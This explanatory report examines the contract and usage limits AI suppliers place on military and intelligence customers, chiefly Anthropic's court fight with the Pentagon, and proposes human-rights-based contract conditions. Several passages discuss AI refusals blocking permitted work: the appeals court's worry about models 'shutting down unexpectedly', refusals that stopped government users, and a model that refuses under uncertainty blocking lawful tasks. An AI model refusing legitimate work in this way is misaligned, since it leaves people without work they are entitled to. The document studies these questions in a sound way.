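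## What AI companies have agreed with governments so far

A company that supplies a model to an army or an intelligence agency can write limits on its use into the contract. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's terms with the US military barred two uses of Claude, the language model that the Maven targeting software relied on. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, wanted both limits removed. The lawsuits that followed made public the contract terms, emails and the government's reasons.

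### What Anthropic allowed and what it barred

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude, some of which Claude Gov shares:

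1. **Training.** Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. **Monitoring.** In the commercial version, software looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov it only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot block anything.
3. **The usage policy.** The customer promises not to use Claude for certain purposes. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

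Both disputed limits were in the usage policy, which Judge Rita Lin called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means or see how the military used the model. If an analyst had used Claude to search Americans' messages, the company would have found out only if somebody told it.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for a job in which a mistake could kill people. A more capable model might one day be reliable enough, but it would make the surveillance problem worse because it could learn more from the same data.

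### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

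The private negotiations stayed polite, but officials came to suspect that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A general could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier's permission during a battle.

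Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange. Amodei had told officials that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

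Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

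Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon had up to six months to phase Claude out. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and American forces used Claude in it through Maven.

### Two laws and two rulings

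In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in the court responsible for it:

| | Section 3252, enacted for the 2011 defence budget | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, secretly add harmful functions or otherwise subvert it | Much the same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
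| What the Secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws therefore include a form of the least-intrusive-means test, but the test protects suppliers from exclusion and does not protect the people whose data the government searches.

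Lin's ruling went against the government on nearly every point. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new version before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

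The only remaining reason was that officials did not trust Anthropic, and Lin found that this distrust came largely from the company's public criticism. Punishing a company for criticising the government violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also held that Section 3252 covers secret sabotage, not open insistence on a contract term. Hegseth had declared less intrusive measures unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. One was to switch from Claude to another supplier. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to do this, and Amodei had offered to help with the changeover.

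The D.C. Circuit had already been more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the chronology.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, read the 2018 law as covering any manipulation that might deny the government the use of a product, whatever the motive. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those refusals had stopped government users more than once. The company might be unable to shut Claude down remotely, but the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic would shape each one. The argument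 over the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. The majority's main worry, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), was "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" required deliberate deception because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". In her view, the word did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

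### Which ruling is more convincing

The majority and Lin were interpreting different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower one. They disagreed about free speech, although they relied on much the same timeline. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and that Hegseth acted only when the company refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the judgment. Lin noted that the two bans had been in force for years without complaint and that officials raised a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public.

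Anthropic refused the term and criticised the demand in the same statement on 26 February, so the timing can't settle this. The memo is better evidence. It says the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, which supports Katsas, and that the company became a threat partly by behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin. An email that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, also supports Lin, because it said the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

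The majority's worry about unexpected refusals is reasonable, but it applies much more to the restrictions trained into Claude than to the contractual ones. The contractual ban on mass surveillance would not make Claude refuse anything. The best-known example of a refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the episode is little evidence of how Claude Gov behaves. Signing the "all lawful uses" term would not have changed Anthropic's training methods. The government's own lawyers argued that the company might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have protected the company.

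The majority's reasoning is weakest on less intrusive measures. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. The legal test covers only milder measures that are "reasonably" available, so cost and delay can count. But the Pentagon could have considered simpler options that didn't require examining every use, such as keeping Claude out of systems that direct weapons while allowing it for office work. Under Strasbourg's procedural version of the test, the failure to consider such options would count against the Pentagon.

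On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 20 November 2026).

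The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and, as MeriTalk reported in April, stop contractors from using it on defence contracts. Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Other parts of the government have kept working with the company. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills.

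### The pressure on other suppliers

Hegseth's January order applies to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor on the day his company lost its biggest military customer, so the memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to.

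The rulings give other suppliers a reason to accept the Pentagon's wording. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

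The government's supporters think suppliers should accept the term. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, writing for AFPI, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic answers that it never claimed a veto over particular operations and that the Pentagon was always free to buy from someone else.

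### The limits side by side

Anthropic's contract, its training of Claude and the Pentagon's preferred term limit the military in different ways:

| Limit | Whom it protects | Ban or test | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of Americans (Anthropic's usage policy) | Americans only | A ban, with exceptions that Anthropic might grant | The military itself, since Anthropic cannot see the prompts | A contract dispute, if Anthropic finds out |
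| No lethal autonomous warfare (Anthropic's usage policy) | Anyone such a weapon might hit | A ban, with exceptions that Anthropic might grant | The military itself | A contract dispute, if Anthropic finds out |
| No help with biological and similar weapons (Claude's training) | Everyone | A ban built into the model | The model, which refuses the request | Nothing automatic, if a user gets round the training |
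| "All lawful uses" (the Pentagon's term) | Whoever American law protects | Whatever American law requires | Government lawyers, Congress and the courts | Whatever American law provides |

Michael's account mentions an exception to only one ban and does not specify which, so the entries on exceptions are uncertain.

A contract dispute is a weak remedy for a secret breach. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next version of Claude or go to court, but it could not switch off the version the military already had. The people under surveillance would have no claim under the contract and would probably never hear of the breach.

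The "all lawful uses" term adds no protection beyond the law that already binds the military. It also lets the government decide, at least at first, what the law permits. For example, the term would let a model analyse the location records that agencies buy without a warrant, as long as the government's view of the law prevails. Amodei had this kind of gap in mind when he said the law had fallen behind. The term also doesn't extend the Covenant's tests to foreigners abroad, since the government denies that they apply there.

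### How the limits would treat the invented searches

If the hypothetical agency is American, has bought Claude on Anthropic's terms and searches 20 million foreigners every month, the surveillance ban doesn't apply to that search, even though it is disproportionate. The Pentagon's version of the policy expressly allows foreign intelligence analysis.

The single search of one city after an informant's warning is proportionate if the law allows it. But if the city is American, the search could easily count as mass surveillance of Americans, and the agency would then have to ask Anthropic for an exception or do without Claude.

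The ban therefore permits the worse search and may forbid the better one. It depends on the nationality and number of people involved, whereas proportionality also depends on the threat, the error rate, the alternatives and what happens to the data afterwards. A ban does have one practical advantage. A company that cannot see classified evidence could not easily assess those additional factors, but it can understand a general description of the planned use.

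The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would stop Claude from choosing and attacking a target without human approval, but it leaves a similar gap. Like the draft UN text on autonomous weapons, it would probably not cover a system such as Lavender, because a person approves each strike.

Taken against the human rights tests, the two bans and the Pentagon's term leave most of the questions out:

- **Essence.** The surveillance ban comes closest to this question, because it draws a line that a security benefit cannot normally justify crossing. But it draws the line only for Americans, while everybody has a right to privacy.
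- **Legal basis.** "All lawful uses" requires one under American law. It does not ask whether that law is clear enough or has adequate safeguards, as the Strasbourg Court would.
- **Legitimate aim.** None of the limits requires the military to name a specific purpose for each use. A general intelligence task is enough.
- **Effectiveness.** Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons concern reliability, but the ban is based on a general judgement about Claude. Nobody has to measure the false positive rate of a particular search or target list.
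- **Less intrusive alternatives.** Neither the usage policy nor the Pentagon's term requires the military to consider whether a search of known suspects' contacts would do.
- **Proportionality.** None of the limits compares the benefit of a use with the harm it does, and foreigners' privacy counts for nothing in the surveillance ban.
- **Independent review.** The contract gives no outside body the power to inspect how the military uses Claude. Congress and the courts can review some uses under American law, but often only after the event.

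## Turning the tests into conditions for supplying a model

A supplier can put the missing human rights questions into its contracts, and the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) give it a reason to do so. Under principle 11, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm they are involved in. This responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws", so a contract that allows any lawful use does not by itself meet it. In armed conflict, companies should also respect the law of war (principle 12).

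What a company should do depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes, it should end its contribution and use its influence to reduce any remaining harm. The right response is less clear when its only link is a product that somebody else misuses, and the company should then consider how much influence it has, how severe the abuse is and whether leaving would itself hurt people (principle 19). If an agency misuses a general-purpose model, the firm that sold it is probably only linked to the harm. If the firm's engineers help the agency tune the model to pick out suspects, the firm probably contributes.

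The principles also call for due diligence, in which a company assesses the risks to people, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them. This should start while the company is still negotiating the contract. The company should also consult the people affected. A secret programme rules that out, but principle 18 suggests consulting independent experts or civil society groups instead. A company that cannot influence an abusive customer should consider ending the relationship.

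None of this is legally binding. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, praised Anthropic's refusal to drop its two bans but argued that the company relied too much on its chief executive's personal values. It urged Anthropic to adopt a formal human rights policy based on the UN principles and to explain how the military had used Claude in the Iran war.

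### The closest precedent: Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already lets outsiders apply human rights tests to some of its decisions. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, rules on whether the company was right to remove a post or leave it up. Meta must obey the ruling on the post but can reject the Board's wider recommendations. The Board takes its test from the Covenant's article on free expression, asking whether Meta's rule was clear and had a legitimate aim, and whether enforcing it was necessary and proportionate.

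The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) concerned a request from a state. In January 2022 the Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review posts containing "Secrets Not Safe", a track by the rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a kind of rap whose performers often boast about violence, and the police feared that this track would provoke gang retaliation. Meta removed a clip from Instagram as a "veiled threat". It also took down 52 other posts, and its software later removed 112 more. The Board went through the steps in order:

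1. **Legality.** Meta's published rule did not explain that a veiled threat needed two kinds of evidence, such as a reference to past violence and confirmation from a local source that it was threatening. The Board told Meta to make this clear.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The rule protected people's lives and safety, so it passed.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The removal failed. The lyrics referred to a shooting in 2017, and nobody had shown that mentioning it five years later put anyone in danger.

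Meta had also misread the lyrics. It thought "mash" meant cannabis and "bun" meant high, but the Board's experts said the words meant "gun" and "shot". The police had supplied both the complaint and the context that made the track look threatening. According to figures that the police later corrected, they sent online platforms 992 requests about music in a year, all concerning drill, which led to 879 removals.

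The Board recommended that Meta require state bodies to say which rule a post breaks and give evidence. An AI supplier could set a similar requirement, because it too receives requests from officials who know more than it does and have an interest in the answer. The police gave the Board a copy of their first request on condition that it stayed confidential, which shows that an outside reviewer can sometimes examine material the public cannot.

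The comparison has limits. Meta could read the lyrics, while an AI company often cannot see what a security agency types. The Board also reviews Meta's own conduct, whereas a supplier would assess its customer's. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* adds that the Board issues only 12 to 16 decisions a year, depends on Meta for funding and cannot review decisions made to comply with local law. The small number of decisions would matter less for AI suppliers, which sign far fewer security contracts than Meta removes posts. The local law restriction would matter more, since a government will usually say its own law allows what it wants to do.

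The Oversight Board's *Reasonable proportionate and effective report* (2025) offers the three-part test to the rest of the industry, though mainly to platforms that moderate speech.

### From posts to AI systems

The Global Network Initiative, which brings companies together with other groups to protect privacy and free expression, applies the tests of legality, legitimacy and necessity to AI infrastructure, model development and deployment in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. Most of the brief is about regulation, but it also covers governments' own use of AI. A restriction on chip exports affects privacy only indirectly, so its effects are hard to trace. A government that uses AI for surveillance is much more directly responsible for the harm. The brief also warns against treating competition with rival countries as a "blank check".

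This suggests that a supplier should apply the tests to each deployment instead of to the sale as a whole. "Intelligence analysis" could mean translating foreign newspapers or ranking a country's journalists by how disloyal they seem, and a single assessment cannot cover both uses.

The US State Department has already published a practical version of such conditions for companies selling abroad. Its voluntary 2020 guidance covers products that can be used for surveillance, including data analytics software not designed for that purpose, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters* (2020) sets out the guidance's eight steps, which include checking the buyer's record, reading the buyer's surveillance laws and putting safeguards in the contract. Under the guidance, vague laws and a lack of independent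 oversight are warning signs. It also recommends that sellers, where practicable, provide access through the cloud or use licence keys that need renewing, so that they can cut off a customer who misuses the product.

### A set of conditions

The conditions below combine these precedents with the courts' tests. They would apply only when a model draws conclusions about identifiable people or helps choose people or places to attack. An agency using a model for payroll, for example, would not have to complete any paperwork.

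Before supplying the model, the company would ask:

| Step | Question to the customer | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | Will the model search a whole population's private messages without a specific threat? | A signed description of the use and the number of people it covers |
| Legal basis | Which published law allows this, and who outside the agency approved it? | The law, and the approval's reference number and expiry date |
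| Legitimate aim | Whom or what is the model looking for, and until when? | One specific objective with an end date |
| Effectiveness | How often is a flag or recommendation right? | Independent tests on realistic data, with separate error rates for people and buildings |
| Alternatives | What narrower use did you compare, and what would it miss? | Both sets of results |
| Proportionality | How many people will be wrongly affected for each success, and what will happen to them? | Signed reasons that include this figure |
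| Safeguards | Who can inspect the logs and stop the use? | Written confirmation from that body |

For an attack, the alternatives step becomes the duty to take precautions, and the proportionality step becomes the weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage.

The answers would then become terms of the contract:

| Step | Contract term | What the company can check | What triggers suspension |
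|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | A ban without exceptions | The volume of data processed | Any confirmed breach |
| Legal basis | Permission to use the model ends when the approval does | A licence key that expires on the same day | No renewed approval, or a court ruling against the law |
| Legitimate aim | A new purpose needs a new form | A separate installation for each purpose | Use by another programme |
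| Effectiveness | New tests for each version | The company's own tests on made-up data | Accuracy below an agreed minimum |
| Alternatives | The customer uses the narrowest version that achieves the aim | A cap on the number of messages or records | Processing above the cap |
| Proportionality | A person reviews each result before anyone acts on it | Whether the software requires a recorded review | Action without review, or more harm than the customer predicted |
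| Safeguards | The overseer gets the logs, and staff may report breaches to it | Whether logging is switched on | The overseer loses access or reports a breach |

An independent overseer with security clearance, such as a judicial commissioner in Britain or an inspector general in the United States, would examine the secret evidence and confirm that each answer was accurate. The company would receive the confirmation and a few figures, but not the evidence. If no such overseer exists, the customer fails the safeguards step, as it would at the European Court of Human Rights.

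A company can enforce some limits on a model's use without reading any messages. If 20 million people each send 50 messages a day, a model that reads them all processes a billion messages daily. A search limited to 10,000 people processes 500,000. A cap of one million messages a day would allow the smaller search and block the larger one. But if the agency installs the model on its own servers, it might be able to remove the cap, so the overseer would have to check that the cap is still working.

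Suspension should normally cover one use, not the whole contract. The company would first report the problem to the overseer, then stop that use after a short notice period. During military operations, withholding the next version might be safer than switching off the current one, since under principle 19 companies should consider the harm that leaving could do.

### A surveillance request

Suppose the hypothetical agency asks for a model to read all 20 million people's messages every month. Its request form states the purpose as "identifying threats to national security". The company rejects this as too broad, and the agency changes it to finding people who are planning attacks in time to stop them. The request still fails at the first step, because it covers the whole population and the agency has no warning of a particular attack.

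The agency then asks to search only the 10,000 people who have been in direct contact with someone from an earlier terrorism case:

1. **Essence.** The search covers a limited group with a known link to terrorism, so the ban doesn't apply.
2. **Legal basis.** The agency names the law and supplies an independent commissioner's approval, which lasts six months. The licence key will expire on the same day.
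3. **Legitimate aim.** The rewritten purpose is specific enough.
4. **Effectiveness.** The commissioner confirms that tests on past plots support the agency's estimate of about 100 flags, 90 of them correct.
5. **Alternatives.** Warrants against named suspects alone would find an estimated 30 plotters.
6. **Proportionality.** Analysts would open the messages of about one innocent person for every nine plotters. The agency agrees to delete unflagged messages within a day and not to pass names to border officers without further evidence.
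7. **Safeguards.** The commissioner will check the grounds for each flag before an analyst opens the file. At ten minutes each, that takes about 17 hours.

The company supplies the model but caps its use at one million messages a day. The contract also says that the agency must stop using it if the commissioner finds that fewer than 10 of the first 50 flags were right. If the agency's estimates are sound, about 45 should be right.

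The result depends on how many plotters had contact with known suspects, which the company cannot establish for itself. If the agency guessed wrong, this should become clear from the first 50 flags, after analysts have opened the messages of perhaps 40 innocent people instead of 20,000.

### A targeting request

Now suppose an army fighting an organised armed group asks for a model to score the 500,000 residents of a city and propose 1,000 fighters to attack. It also wants the model to check 1,000 buildings already on its strike list for signs of civilian use. An officer will approve every strike.

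The first use passes the early steps because there is an armed conflict, the law of war allows attacks on fighters, and a human makes the final decision. It fails on effectiveness because the army tested the model against the labels it was trained on. The army reports that 90% of the names are right, but rescue workers mislabelled as fighters, as in the Lavender data, would count as correct in that test. The army also plans to spend ten minutes on each name and has no second source of information, so it cannot show that it would do everything feasible to verify its targets. The company refuses but would reconsider if the army had independent test results and a separate source for each name.

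The second use is much easier to approve because it is meant to catch mistakes. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 buildings are really in civilian use and the model warns about 24 of them. If the officers' own checks would find half of those the model missed, three mistakes would remain. But if the officers take the lack of a warning as clearance and stop checking, six would remain. More would also remain if the officers and the model relied on the same outdated records.

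The company therefore supplies the tool on the condition that a building without a warning still needs the normal checks. If the army strikes a building before anyone has resolved a warning about it, the military's inspector general must investigate. Cutting off the tool immediately would be a mistake, because the army would keep striking buildings without its warnings.

### Building the limits into the model

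Yuval Shany, the international lawyer who worked on the UN Human Rights Committee's guide to the right to life, would put the safeguards in the model itself. In January 2026 Anthropic published an 84-page "constitution", which sets out the values it wants Claude to follow. *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany 2026) points out that the document never mentions human rights, although a 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Shany proposes adding human rights to the constitution, along with a requirement that any use in armed conflict comply with the law of war. For example, before recommending an attack, Claude might remind officers to verify the target in real time.

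This would be useful in a classified network, where the model may be the only part of the company's safeguards that is present. But the prompt and documents a model receives don't establish whether a judge approved the search, how many plotters there are or what a narrower search would find. A model that refused whenever these facts were uncertain would often block lawful work.

Customers may also ask for fewer refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

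Shany's example of verification suggests a compromise. The model could prompt the user for missing information and record the answer instead of refusing. If an officer uses it to get a recommendation for a building to attack, it could request the date of the latest image and a second source. That would slow the officer by a minute or two and leave a record for the overseer. The model would refuse only the few things the contract bans completely.

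### Should companies be gatekeepers?

Many people who share Anthropic's concerns still object to giving a company this role. One practical objection is that suppliers cannot see classified use, and Microsoft's experience supports it. In May 2025, Microsoft reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments. In August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms already prohibited this.

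A second review found evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's account. According to Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft looked at its own business records, including how much storage the ministry had used in the Netherlands, and did not open the customer's files. It disabled some of the ministry's services. Smith, the company's president, thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain.

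A supplier can therefore learn something from volumes and bills, but it may need a journalist or a whistleblower to tell it where to look. Even basic contract terms can be hard to find. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) used records that The Intercept had to sue the US government to get. The conditions should therefore apply mainly before the company supplies anything, when the customer still has a reason to answer its questions. Afterwards, the company would depend heavily on the overseer.

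The objection about democracy is more fundamental. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with both of Anthropic's bans but thinks voters and their representatives should set such limits. Nobody elected the company's leaders, and the company could quietly remove the limits under a new chief executive or pressure from shareholders.

He is right that a company should not decide how a country defends itself. But a company that declines to sell a product for one purpose leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere, build it or pass a law. Human rights tests also have a stronger democratic basis than a chief executive's values, because governments negotiated and ratified the treaties they come from. The company would still have to interpret the tests, so it should leave as much of that judgement as possible to a public overseer. The conditions above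 do that for every step except the bans.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, gives the main argument for letting suppliers set conditions. Courts often defer to the government on national security, and agencies under pressure after an attack are unlikely to restrain themselves, so a supplier may be one of the few outsiders able to say no. Berger also wants companies to publish clear policies, because cutting off an agency without warning could endanger people.

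Governments can also switch suppliers. After The Guardian's first article, the Israeli unit quickly moved its data, reportedly to Amazon Web Services, according to JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*. An Israeli official said the military had lost no operational capability. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the unit from using other Israeli military accounts, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025).

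Retaliation is another risk. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to the supply chain designation and, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the collapse of a $200 million contract. A smaller company might not survive the same treatment.

The strongest objection is that one supplier's conditions may change only who gets the contract. Principle 19 suggests that companies can gain influence by working with others, and if the main suppliers all used the same conditions, a customer would have fewer ways round them. There are signs that this is possible. IHRB reports that after a public backlash OpenAI revised its own Pentagon deal to bar mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. At least on paper, the Pentagon ended up with limits from its replacement supplier close to those it had rejected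 from Anthropic. The same public pressure might not arise if the people affected were foreign or the company were less well known.

A customer could also manipulate the answers. If only one flag in 112 identifies a plotter, an agency could still report that one in five is correct by counting every flag "worth a second look". The contract has to define its terms, for example by counting a flag as correct only if the overseer finds grounds for a warrant. Flat bans are harder to manipulate, but customers can still argue about what they cover.

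Gantt also worries that private limits reduce the pressure for public ones. He notes that Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 after public exposure of domestic spying, and fears that a contract clause nobody hears about would give people nothing to protest against. He argues that voters would have learned less about the government's plans for military AI if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms.

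That is a good argument against secret conditions. If companies published their forms and yearly totals of the requests they had approved, refused and suspended, legislators would have evidence they now lack to base a law on. Companies could also promise to replace a condition with the statutory rule once a legislature passes one that protects people at least as well. Anthropic called for a "statutory process" in June 2026, when the government made it disable its newest models.

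Finally, American officials could object that US law does not use these tests. Domestic courts mostly don't, but two parties can agree on a standard that the law doesn't impose. The US government also uses similar language itself, since Executive Order 14086 requires signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate. State Department guidance encourages American companies to check whether a foreign buyer's surveillance laws are consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It would be awkward to argue that the same questions are improper when the buyer is the US government, though officials could reply that American courts and Congress already supervise it.

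### Bans, tests or both

A supplier could use only flat bans, use only the tests, or ban a few uses and test the rest. Bans are quick to apply and easy to explain, but only if their wording is clear. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of Lawfare, supports Anthropic's lawsuit but thinks the company's two bans need refinement. In *The Situation*, Wittes (2026) points out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American law. Taken literally, the term could cover cameras that compare the faces of visitors to the Pentagon with pictures of known terrorists. He also asks whether the ban on lethal autonomous warfare would stop Claude from running missile defences, which aim at machines but can kill people with falling debris.

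Wittes would limit the surveillance ban to covert collection of bulk data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process. He would extend it beyond communications, for example to satellites, but exclude the analysis of data that the government already holds. If the ban covered that analysis, he argues, it might block the study of vaccination records, or of where Americans live in an area the military is considering bombing.

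Excluding analysis from the ban would remove most of the protection, because reading and interpreting data is what a language model does. An agency could collect the messages with other software and then have Claude analyze them. His examples support a narrower exception. A ban on drawing conclusions about identifiable people would still allow researchers to count vaccinations and planners to map where civilians live. His idea of limiting the ban to covert surveillance is useful, because only the ordinary tests would then apply to the Pentagon's cameras.

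With those changes, the company could keep three bans:

- It would not supply a model to search a whole population's private messages or records covertly for unknown suspects without a specific warning, whatever their nationality.
- It would not let a model attack a person unless a human had decided to attack that person.
- It would not help to draw up lists of people to kill outside armed conflict.

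The three options give different results for four requests:

| Request | Anthropic's two bans | Tests alone | Revised bans, with tests for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 20 million foreigners' messages every month | Allows it | Refuse it, if the customer's figures are honest | Refuse it under a ban |
| Search an American city once, after a specific warning | Probably forbid it without an exception | Allow it | Allow it after testing |
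| Score a city's residents for attack, with a person approving each name | Allow it | Refuse it without better evidence | Refuse it without better evidence |
| Match visitors' faces at the Pentagon's entrance | Unclear | Probably allow it | Probably allow it after testing |

Using the tests alone leads to the same decisions as combining them with a ban, but only if the customer reports its figures honestly and the company applies the tests firmly every time. Neither is safe to assume when a contract is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A ban takes the most dangerous requests out of negotiation.

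The combined option is the best of the three, but its first ban would make a company refuse some searches that a court might accept, because the European Court of Human Rights allows bulk interception of foreign communications in principle. The company might also refuse a future system with so few false positives that the search would be proportionate. It could deal with this by reviewing its bans in public every two years and changing them only in response to independent test results. It should not change them while negotiating a contract that they would affect.
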